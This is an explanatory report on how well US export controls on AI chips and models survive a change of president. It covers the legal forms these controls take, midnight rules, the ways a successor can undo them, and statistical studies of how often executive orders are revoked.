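# How well US AI and compute controls survive a change of president

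## How AI and compute controls are made, and what it means for one to last

The United States restricts who may buy its most advanced AI chips, and more recently it has begun to restrict access to some AI models. It does this mainly through export controls, which require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Congress supplied the legal authority, and the executive branch does nearly everything else. It sets the computing power above which a chip needs a license, names the countries and companies it considers a concern, and decides how readily to grant licenses. A new president takes charge of that branch on January 20 and can rewrite much of what the previous president put in place.

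The presidency has changed hands twice since 2018, when Washington began tightening controls on chips for China. It passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in January 2021, and from Biden to Trump in January 2025. Both handovers crossed party lines, so neither shows what happens when a president hands over to an ally. Because of that gap and the small sample, some of the evidence has to come from the record of rules issued late in a president's term in other fields.

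### The law, the agency and the rulebook

The authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It lets the president regulate exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications, and directs the president to act mainly through the Commerce Department. Unlike its predecessors, ECRA has no expiration date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Earlier statutes kept lapsing, and from 1994 to 2018, apart from one ten-month renewal, presidents kept the controls in force by invoking emergency powers. ECRA made the power to control exports permanent, but it leaves the executive to decide which chips need a license.

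Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this job. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), includes a list that gives each sensitive item a classification number. That number, together with the destination, the buyer and the intended use, determines whether an exporter has to apply for permission, a duty called the license requirement. For AI chips, the requirement depends heavily on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The EAR also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a control on an AI model can affect a company's own engineers.

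The license review policy is a separate standard that officials use to judge license applications. They may start from a presumption of denial, in which case the applicant should expect to be refused, or review each case individually, which leaves the outcome open. The government can change the review policy without changing the license requirement, and vice versa. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China but switched the review from presumed denial to case-by-case, on certain conditions. BIS expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

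BIS does not judge alone. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Disputes climb through three committees, the top one a board of cabinet secretaries, and can end on the president's desk. A new president therefore changes the senior judges even where the rules stay as they were. Nor does BIS always hold the pen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury Department ordered and wrote the chip rule that BIS published in November 2026. (The odd phrase in that title is official vocabulary. Federal texts have used "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI" since an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)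 announced in September.)

Two other tools matter for China. The Entity List names foreign organizations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a license to supply them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS widened this rule to cover any company in the world that used US equipment to produce chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

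### From a letter to a statute

A control can take several legal forms, and they differ in how much work it takes to change them.

A letter is the easiest control to impose. BIS can privately "inform" a single company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, and according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, this alone triggers a license requirement for the recipient. BIS has often sent such letters before issuing a general rule. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), the agency wrote to Nvidia and others before it released its first broad chip controls in 2022, and in October 2023 it again told Nvidia to comply immediately with requirements that the rest of the industry had until November 17 to meet.

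Commerce sent its most sweeping letter so far to an AI developer. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented, although the underlying power was familiar. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Within three weeks, under the same president, Commerce lifted the restriction with another letter after Anthropic agreed to terms that, according to DW, included cooperating with the government on security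 risks.

Guidance, which is about as light, tells exporters how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads its own regulations and sometimes which parts it means to apply. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a short notice from May 31, BIS left the wording of the Export Administration Regulations unchanged but said it was enforcing one paragraph only for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

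License review policy is harder to rank. The review standard is written into the EAR, so officially changing it takes a rule, as in January 2026. But officials can also grant more or fewer licenses under the same standard, so review policy belongs near the easy-to-change end of the ranking. BIS said in October 2023 that it could still approve an application on its merits under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology of the chip controls.

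A president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress or an agency, and a successor can revoke it just as fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one order about notices to union workers: George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to the younger Bush, described another order as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with". Many orders also need an agency to write the details. Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese chips and AI needed a Treasury rule, which followed in 2024.

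Agency rules are supposed to be harder to undo. To remove a final rule, a new administration has to go through rulemaking again, which for most agencies means publishing a proposal, taking public comment and then issuing a final text. BIS can skip the first two steps, because ECRA exempts its rules from advance notice, public comment and any delay before they take effect. It often issues an interim final rule, which is binding immediately, and takes comment afterwards. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect on the day it was published. A new administration can therefore replace a BIS rule more easily than an equivalent rule from, say, the Environmental Protection Agency. It still has to draft, clear and publish the replacement, which takes more work than issuing a letter.

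A statute is the hardest control to undo, since repeal needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Congress could make BIS's chip rules harder to undo by writing them into law. It can also cancel recent rules through a fast-track procedure under the Congressional Review Act.

This ranking reflects how much effort a successor would need to undo each control. It is a poor guide to whether a successor will want to, since a president who agrees with a control that is easy to undo may keep it for years.

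### The midnight period

The midnight period is the time between the November election and the inauguration on January 20, and a midnight rule is one that an agency issues during it. The period lasted 78 days in 2020–21 and 76 days in 2024–25.

Administrations tend to issue more rules shortly before they leave office. The Congressional Research Service's *Midnight Rulemaking*, from 2016, counted major rules, broadly those with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies published 53 of them in the second half of 2000, at the end of Clinton's presidency, compared with 30 in the same months of 1999. Under George W. Bush, the count rose from 41 in late 2007 to 63 in late 2008. One Bush official said appointees rush to finish their work before they return to private life. They also know that a finished rule takes effort to remove, so issuing one is a way to leave a legacy, especially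 when the other party is about to take over.

Much of the late output, however, is routine. A 2012 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that most midnight rules came from agencies finishing tasks already under way or meeting deadlines they did not control. A December date alone therefore does not prove that anyone was trying to bind the next president.

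A new president still has reasons to scrutinize late rules. Some carry out policies the president campaigned against, and the president is under pressure to show results in the first hundred days. Critics add that the officials behind a midnight rule no longer face the voters, and that hurried rules may not have been reviewed thoroughly.

Export controls fit this pattern, except that BIS can start later than ordinary agencies and still finish in time. In May 2008, Bush's chief of staff told agencies to propose by June 1 any rule they hoped to complete that year. BIS can conceive, write and impose a control entirely within the midnight period, and the next administration can use the same fast process to remove it.

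The table lists the main controls that faced one of the two handovers. The dates are publication dates in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though BIS sometimes releases a text a few days earlier.

| Control | Published | Days before the handover | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | May 19, 2020 | 246 | Interim final rule |
| Military End User List | December 23, 2020 | 28 | Final rule |
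| October 2022 chip rule | October 13, 2022 | 830 | Interim final rule |
| October 2023 chip rule | October 25, 2023 | 453 | Interim final rule |
| December 2024 rule on memory and chipmaking tools | December 5, 2024 | 46 | Interim final rule |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | 5 | Interim final rule |
| Foundry due diligence rule | January 16, 2025 | 4 | Interim final rule |

The Military End User List names organizations that can receive certain goods only under license because of a risk of military use. The 2022 rule introduced the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China, and the 2023 rule extended them to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits. The December 2024 rule added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced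 Computing* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule set up tiered licensing of AI chips worldwide and covered the weights, or learned numerical parameters, of some AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) dealt with the checks that foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, should run on their customers.

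Four of the seven are midnight rules. All seven are agency rules, which limits what they can reveal about the other forms.

### Four levels of durability

On the same day, a control can count as having survived a change of president by one measure but not by another.

The simplest check is whether a control's text is still in the regulations, which anyone can look up. The text stays there until a new rule formally removes it, which is called rescission.

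An agency may announce that it will not apply a rule that remains on the books, which is called non-enforcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined such a case in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It found that a blanket instruction to BIS staff had in practice suspended the licensing duties in a rule that "remains legally in effect". A company that read only the regulations would not have known about the suspension.

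Another level is strictness, meaning whether officials still judge license applications as severely as before. A requirement can stay in the text and be enforced against violators, yet restrain very little because nearly every applicant gets a license. Strictness is the hardest level to observe from outside. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that BIS had not issued its annual public reports on trade with China since 2022. A newer law requires BIS to report licensing details to Congress each year, which helps legislators more than the public.

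The last level is substance. After a formal repeal, a later rule may restore the core of the old control under a new name, perhaps with different thresholds or a different list of countries. Deciding whether it has done so takes judgment, but a fair test is whether it restricts the same kind of transaction for much the same reason.

A control can last at one of these levels and not at another. Suppose that ten days before leaving office, an administration publishes an interim final rule that requires a license to ship powerful AI chips to an imaginary country, Norland, with a presumption of denial. The new president leaves the text unchanged, and over the next two years BIS fines two companies for shipping without a license. The control has lasted by those measures. But in the same two years BIS approved 46 of the 50 license applications that exporters filed, so Norland has still been getting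 the chips.

In the third year BIS rescinds the rule, which ends both its text and its enforcement, though it had stopped being strict long before. Four months later, after reports that Norland has been passing chips on to a third country, the same administration issues its own rule requiring a license for any large data center in Norland, which restores much of the substance. A researcher counting repeals would record the loss of the Norland rule in year three, although a chip exporter would have noticed the difference in year one.

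## Legal analysis: the ways a new president can undo a late control

A new president has several ways to undo an inherited control. Some take a day but leave the text on the books, while others take months and remove it. Much depends on how much procedure the law requires, and it requires unusually little for export controls. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how agencies make rules and lets people challenge them in court. ECRA exempts export controls from most of that law, including the parts on court review.

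### The inauguration-day freeze

Since Ronald Reagan, every president who took over from the other party has started by freezing pending rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that George H. W. Bush, who succeeded a president of his own party, did not. The freeze is a memorandum to agency heads. Its current form requires one of the new president's appointees to approve any new rule before an agency sends it for publication. Agencies must withdraw rules that they have sent to the Federal Register but that have not yet been published, and should consider postponing for 60 days rules that have been published but have not taken effect.

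A new administration has little time to stop rules that are awaiting publication. On January 20, 2025, the acting budget director, Matthew Vaeth (2025), told agencies in *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* that to stop a rule scheduled for publication on January 22, they had to get a letter to the Federal Register by noon on January 21. He complained that the outgoing administration had "hastily published" an edition on Sunday, January 19, and dated it January 21. Agencies could no longer withdraw the rules in that edition, but they could still postpone them.

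Even withdrawing an unpublished rule carries some legal risk. In January 2017 the Agriculture Department withdrew a rule against the abuse of show horses that the Federal Register had put on public display but not yet printed. Five years later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, held that the department should have asked for public comment before withdrawing it. Vaeth referred agencies' questions about that case to the budget office's lawyers.

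George W. Bush's freeze in 2001 covered 371 final rules, and agencies delayed at least 90 of them. A year later, most of the 90 had taken effect. Agencies had altered nine, replaced three and withdrawn one without a replacement, according to audit figures that the Congressional Research Service cites.

The freeze affects chip rules even less, because BIS can put a rule into effect immediately. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the handover and two days before it appeared in print, so the new administration could not postpone its effective date. But companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, according to GAO, which gave the incoming officials almost four months to decide what to do about it.

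### Moving a date

An effective date is the day a rule becomes law, and a compliance date is the day companies have to start obeying it. Under the APA, a change to a rule's effective date is itself a rule and needs the same procedure as any other rule. Many agencies have avoided that procedure. In 2001 most of them announced their delays and cited one of the APA's exceptions to public comment. A 60-day delay is often over before a judge can rule on it.

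The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was less successful in 2017, when it suspended parts of an Obama-era rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites for 90 days while it reconsidered them. Environmental groups sued, and within a month the D.C. Circuit threw out the suspension in *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt*. The judges called such an order "tantamount to amending or revoking a rule", so the EPA needed either a statute that allowed the delay or the full APA process. The ruling is probably why, eight years later, Vaeth urged agencies to give reasons specific to each rule and to seek comment on any delay longer than 60 days.

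The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can postpone a rule without first considering public comments. On September 30, 2025, it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Forty-one days later, it suspended the rule for a year. It had requested and received comments on the rule, but according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), it did not consider them before the suspension. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027, again without prior comment. The same administration made and suspended the rule, but a successor could follow the same steps.

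### Orders, announcements and licenses

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office in 2025. Revocation usually carries little legal risk, because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" and so is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. But revoking an order does not repeal rules that agencies have already issued under it, which the agencies have to repeal separately.

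Occasionally a law lets a president impose a restriction but not lift it. Obama closed large parts of the Arctic and Atlantic to oil drilling under a statute on offshore leasing, and Trump tried to reopen them in 2017. A federal judge in Alaska ruled in 2019 that the statute let presidents close waters but left reopening them to Congress. An appeals court later set that ruling aside as moot because Biden had revoked Trump's order, so the question remains open. ECRA doesn't raise this problem for chips, because it gives the executive broad power to decide which items need a license, and on any ordinary reading that includes the power to drop a license requirement.

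A new administration can stop enforcing a control simply by announcing that it will. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they should not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation, although a blanket policy is easier to challenge than a decision about one offender. GAO considers such an announcement a rule that Congress can cancel under the Congressional Review Act. Much of the remaining risk falls on companies. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could in theory pursue a firm for ignoring a rule that was still in the regulations. The firm would have a good defense, because the government had publicly said it would not enforce the rule, but it would still prefer to avoid the case.

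When an agency stops enforcing a rule, it can also be unclear which requirements still apply. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, parts of which only wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure for the next year and a half whether those parts still applied.

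A president can also loosen a control less visibly through license reviews. Changing the written review standard requires a published rule, as with the H200, but officials can approve more applications under the old standard without publishing anything. The other departments that review licenses can object, but a president who has appointed their heads can usually get them to agree. Outsiders may not notice the change for months, and probably no one could sue over it.

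### Why ordinary rules are slow to undo

None of these tools removes a final rule from the regulations; to do that, an ordinary agency must go through rulemaking again. It commonly allows at least 30 days for comments, and in most cases it must wait another 30 days after publishing the final text before the repeal takes effect. An agency may skip the comments if it has "good cause", meaning that taking them would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts review claims of good cause and sometimes reject them. The law's drafters did not intend the exception as an "escape clause", according to the Congressional Research Service.

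The agency also has to give reasons that a court will accept. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the Reagan administration's repeal of a Carter administration rule requiring carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Reagan's officials had repealed the rule in 1981, largely because they expected drivers to detach the belts. The Court held that an agency must justify removing a rule as carefully as making one, and it faulted the officials for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone.

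*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. After years of letting isolated swear words pass, the Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat them as violations. The Court said that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it, and that it need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

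Reliance mattered a great deal in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. In 2017 the first Trump administration tried to end DACA, a program that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Nobody in the case disputed that the administration could end the program, but in 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the attempt because officials had not weighed how people had relied on it, such as by pursuing careers and degrees, and had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits that came with it. DACA had begun in 2012 as a memorandum, with no public comment, yet it was still in place almost three years after the administration tried to end it.

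A company that had relied on a particular chip rule when spending billions on data centers could make much the same argument, but under ECRA it would have almost nowhere to raise it.

### What ECRA leaves out

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions. The loss of judicial review probably matters more than the loss of public comment. *State Farm*, *Fox* and *Regents* rest on the APA provision that lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. Without it, a judge ordinarily has no basis for asking whether BIS explained its decision well, considered alternatives or thought about reliance.

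The same section does require the president to notify one Senate and one House committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons for it. It sets no waiting period, and the committees have no veto.

BIS invokes the exemption almost automatically, and has used it to impose, loosen and suspend restrictions. In the H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it wrote that the changes "can be imposed in a final rule without prior notice and comment". It used nearly the same words in both notices suspending the Affiliates Rule.

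A GAO opinion from May 2026 makes this slightly less clear. When GAO described the steps that Commerce still had to take to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the APA's section on notice and comment as a general reference in a footnote, and never mentioned the exemption. But the opinion was about whether Commerce had to report its announcement to Congress, and the procedure for rescission was a side issue. In any case, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the rule that November, took effect on publication and invited comments for 60 days afterwards.

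A company can still sue on the ground that BIS violated the Constitution, for instance by denying it due process, or that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to put it on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labor, an accusation the company disputes. The D.C. Circuit (2022) refused to suspend the listing, because such a claim requires showing that the agency plainly broke a clear command in the statute. FedEx lost a similar case the same month over its liability for packages that break export rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared *ultra vires* claims in general to a Hail Mary pass.

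Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had more success challenging a designation made under a different law. The Defense Department named it a Chinese military company on January 14, 2021, six days before the handover. That decision was subject to the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and within two months a federal judge blocked it because the evidence and reasoning were too weak. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, notes that companies on the Entity List cannot use the APA this way.

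Judges may yet become less accommodating to the government. In 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Moloney (2025) considers the wider rollback of agency power a particular concern for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" to justify its listings. Controls on AI models may also raise free-speech questions that controls on chips do not. In *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning extends to model weights.

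All of these arguments help people challenging a restriction. A president who removes one faces less legal risk, because the companies best placed to sue are the ones that benefit. When an administration repeals a pollution rule, states and environmental groups can usually find someone harmed by the pollution. It is much harder to show a federal court that selling chips to a Chinese company has injured any particular person or organization.

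### Two repeals side by side

A rule about migratory birds shows roughly how long it ordinarily takes to undo a late rule. On January 7, 2021, thirteen days before Trump left office, the Interior Department published a rule under which companies would face no penalty for killing migratory birds by accident, for example in oil pits. It was due to take effect on February 8, but the Biden administration postponed it to March 8, when it took effect. Interior proposed to revoke the rule on May 7 and published the revocation on October 4. The revocation took effect on December 3, ten and a half months after the handover. This was quick because the rule was new and Interior had nothing complicated to put in its place. Trump's first administration took 33 months to publish its repeal of Obama's Clean Water Rule, which had defined the streams and wetlands under federal protection.

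For comparison, suppose that the new president this time wants to remove immediately the rule on chip exports to the imaginary country of Norland, which BIS published ten days before the handover. The months in the table are rough estimates. For the environmental rule, the low end follows the bird case and the high end allows for a more contested repeal. The estimates for the chip rule draw on how quickly BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule.

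| Step | Midnight environmental rule | Midnight chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Postpone the effective date, if it has not passed | Announce non-enforcement, since the rule is already in force |
| Draft the repeal and clear it within the government | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 3 months, including notice to two committees |
| Publish a proposal and take comments | 1 to 2 months | Not required |
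| Answer the comments and clear a final text | 4 to 12 months | Not required |
| Publish the repeal and wait for it to take effect | 1 to 2 months | Same day |
| Total | 9 to 22 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Lawsuits afterwards | Likely, and they can undo the repeal | Unlikely, and hard to win |

During those months, companies usually still have to comply with the environmental rule unless the agency finds a lawful way to suspend it. Norland, by contrast, could receive chips within a week.

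### Is what is cheap to make also cheap to unmake?

Chip controls are legally as easy to repeal as to impose. An agency must follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, and the law requires very little procedure of BIS. In practice, repeal can take much longer than the law requires. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of the handover but took 22 months to remove it, although it could legally have done so within a day.

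Part of the delay in cases like this comes from clearance within the government. BIS classed the H200 rule as "significant" under a standing executive order, so the White House's regulatory office has to review it. State, Defense and Energy also have an interest in any chip rule, and they may disagree with Commerce or with each other. Presidents impose these checks on their own administrations and can waive them, so the checks do little to slow a president who is set on a repeal. They slow an administration much more when it has not decided what it wants.

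Drafting also takes time, because a new control usually adds exceptions, definitions and cross-references throughout the EAR, and later rules build on them. Suspending the six-week-old Affiliates Rule took at least 29 separate instructions for changing the text. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removing the AI Diffusion Rule amended ten parts of the regulations and kept some existing provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing. The small group of specialists that does this work also writes the new controls that a president may care about more. If the administration wants a replacement ready on the day of the repeal, the repeal has to wait for it.

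Text already in the regulations stays there unless someone acts to remove it. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, after which the restrictions would return automatically, so it had to publish another notice in November 2026 to keep them suspended. Once companies have paid for compliance staff and screening software, some would also rather keep a familiar rule than learn a new one.

The most durable policy in this field may be an advisory opinion that BIS issued in January 2009, in the last days of George W. Bush's presidency. It concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. The opinion was a permission in about the least formal legal form available, and any of the next three presidents could have withdrawn it with another letter. BIS instead reaffirmed it in 2014, and Chinese companies could use foreign data centers to rent time on American chips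 they were not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS narrowed the opinion only in November 2026, after four changes of president.

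## Statistical studies: how often late rules and executive orders are reversed

The 2009 opinion on rented computing power outlasted four changes of president, but it is a single case and probably an unusual one. Several researchers have tracked what later presidents did with large numbers of late rules and executive orders. None of these studies separates out export controls, but their results still provide a base rate, a starting estimate to adjust up or down for the details of a particular chip rule.

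### How big is the midnight rush?

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, studied the records of OIRA, the White House office that reviews important rules before agencies publish them. Its working paper, *Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review Time*, found that agencies send OIRA about 7 percent more "economically significant" rules (roughly, those with the largest effects on the economy) in midnight periods.

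Seven percent is small compared with the increases in published major rules at the end of the Clinton and George W. Bush presidencies, which were 77 and 54 percent over the same months a year earlier. The Congressional Research Service also counted the economically significant rules that OIRA reviewed, which gave different results. OIRA reviewed only 10 percent more in the last six months of 2000 than in the same months of 1999, but 64 percent more in the last six months of 2008 than in the same months of 2007. These figures include proposals as well as final rules, and each compares only two half-years, so an unusually quiet or busy year can distort them.

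A surge also leaves less time to review each rule. The Mercatus paper estimates that one extra economically significant submission shortens the average review by about half a day. If review improves rules, more weak ones get through at the end of a term, and the next administration has an easy reason to reopen them.

The Cato Institute (2016) tested whether presidents finish important rules early to avoid the carryover window, which gives a new Congress a fresh chance to cancel rules from late in the previous session. In presidential election years from 1996 to 2016, OIRA approved an average of 4.6 major rules in the month before the window opened, compared with 4.1 in other years. For rules of all sizes, the averages were 21.5 and 17.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only six election years, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

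The Obama administration had expected to finish a rule on overtime pay in July 2016 but finished it in May, so it may have hurried to keep the next Congress from overturning the rule under the Congressional Review Act. The deadline for avoiding that review is hard to aim for because it depends on when Congress adjourns. In 2016 the estimated date moved from May 17 to about May 23 after Congress stayed in session longer than planned.

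A late date is also a poor guide to how a rule was made. The study for the Administrative Conference, which found most midnight rules to be routine, found some strategic timing but concluded that the practice was less unseemly than its reputation. *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) examined the Federal Register documents for nearly 1,000 rules to see whether agencies in a hurry gave the public less opportunity to comment. It found no less opportunity for midnight rules, and more than usual when an agency had proposed a rule early in the president's term but only finished it in the midnight period.

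One example is a January 2021 rule from the Environmental Protection Agency that limited the use of studies whose underlying data is not public. The agency had proposed it early in Trump's first term, extended the comment period, held a hearing and then published a revised proposal. A federal court later threw the rule out, which shows that years of preparation don't guarantee a rule will last, though they can answer the complaint that it was hurried.

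Outsiders usually can't tell whether a chip rule from the last week of a presidency took two weeks or two years to prepare, because BIS often issues these rules without first publishing a proposal.

### What successors did with late rules

*After Midnight*, a 2005 law review article by Jason Loring and Liam Roth, tracked whether new administrations repealed, amended or left alone the midnight rules of their predecessors. It covered the handovers from George H. W. Bush to Clinton and from Clinton to George W. Bush. Outright repeal was the least common result both times.

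The audit of George W. Bush's 2001 freeze found similar results. Of the 371 rules under the freeze, agencies had altered, replaced or withdrawn 13 a year later, or 3.5 percent of the total and about 14 percent of the rules they had delayed.

An ordinary repeal can easily take more than a year, however, so some of the rules counted as surviving in early 2002 may have been repealed later. Both sets of figures also come from a period when Congress had used its fast-track veto only once, so agencies had to do nearly all the work of reversal themselves.

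A bigger problem is that these counts treat every rule alike. If a new president objects to only five of 371 late rules and removes all five, the reversal rate is still just 1.3 percent. A low rate may mean that late rules are hard to remove, or that nobody wanted to remove most of them.

### Measuring how long an executive order lasts

Executive orders are better documented. Tables that the National Archives kept for many years show whether and when a president revoked each order, and the records are fairly complete from 1937 onward. Orders also resemble chip rules in that the law makes both easy to undo.

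The share of orders that a later president has revoked can mislead, because older orders have had more time to be revoked. An order from 1940 has had more than 80 years, while an order from 2012 had existed for only about a year when one of the main studies stopped counting in 2013. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a drug trial ends with many patients still alive, accounts for this difference. It estimates the hazard, which is how likely an order that has lasted to a given age is to be revoked at that age. An order still in force when the data ends counts as having survived at least that long.

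The Cox model, a widely used form of survival analysis, shows how the hazard varies with an order's features and with political conditions:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here t is the order's age, and h₀(t) is the hazard at that age for a reference order. Each x describes the order or its surroundings. For instance, x₁ could be 1 if the president who signed the order faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and 0 otherwise. Whenever a president revokes an order, the model compares it with the other orders that were still in force at the same age, and it estimates the b's from the differences. Researchers don't have to assume how the underlying hazard changes with age. If b₁ is −0.22, then exp(−0.22) is about 0.8, so orders signed under an opposing Congress have a 20 percent lower hazard at every age.

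### What the models found

*The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity* (Thrower 2017) applies survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Some of its variables were fixed when the order was signed, such as whether the order concerned foreign policy or cited a recent statute. Others changed from year to year, including the ideological distance between the signing president and the sitting one.

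Orders were more likely to be revoked when the two presidents were further apart ideologically. Orders signed while the other party controlled Congress (divided government) lasted longer, which Thrower attributes to presidents writing more moderate orders in that situation. Foreign policy orders and those based on recent statutes also lasted longer. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of student notes on the article, reports that the hazard of revocation was 20 percent lower for orders signed under divided government, 30 percent lower for those with recent statutory authority and 24 percent lower for those on foreign policy. These figures are best treated as rough.

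Reductions like these have modest effects over a president's time in office. *Between Two Fires*, a later study by Thrower, found that the average order had a 1.1 percent chance of being revoked in any given year. If that chance stayed constant, presidents would revoke 8.5 percent of orders within eight years. If it were 20 percent lower, they would revoke 6.8 percent.

These factors give mixed predictions for chip controls. Their connection to foreign policy should help them last, but ECRA, passed in 2018, is too old to count as a recent statute in Thrower's later study, which includes only those passed within the previous year. The Biden administration issued its October 2022 chip rule while Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, and the AI Diffusion Rule while Republicans did. Divided government should have made the second rule safer, but it is the one BIS has since removed. Two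 rules can't refute a statistical tendency, but there is good reason to doubt that this one applies here, because an opposing Congress has little chance to moderate a rule that takes effect immediately, a week before the president leaves office.

The tendency may not be robust. Lowande and Poznansky (2024) reran the 2017 analysis in *Executive action that lasts* and found that the original data attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president. The data also treated 212 orders issued after an election as if they had come before it, an error that matters for research on the midnight period. Correcting these errors left the results broadly similar, but in their supplement Lowande and Poznansky report that they could make the estimated effect of each main variable positive, negative or insignificant by changing which control variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the two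 presidents was the most robust.

They also found that a single order accounted for about 23 percent of all the revocations in the original data. In that order, issued in 1986, Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. It set a record and brought his deregulation campaign some favorable publicity, but it changed almost no policy.

Lowande and Poznansky studied almost 6,500 orders issued from 1937 to January 2021. They checked whether a president revoked each one during the next full presidential term. Presidents never revoked about 75 percent of the orders. The chance of revocation in the next term was 11 percent, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party. Orders issued under unified government were about 3 points more likely to be revoked.

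A change of party matters, but most of the revocations in the study's data came from presidents of the same party as the one who had signed the order. In 29 percent of cases, the president who signed the order also revoked it. Many of these revocations are routine, as when a president replaces an order with an updated version.

According to the supplement, orders from the end of a term had less than half the odds of revocation of other orders in the statistical model, all else being equal. That would lower an 11 percent chance of revocation to about 5 percent. The model included end-of-term timing only as a control, and the most likely explanation is that presidents sign many uncontroversial orders before leaving office. Still, the result does not support the idea that new presidents single out orders because they are late.

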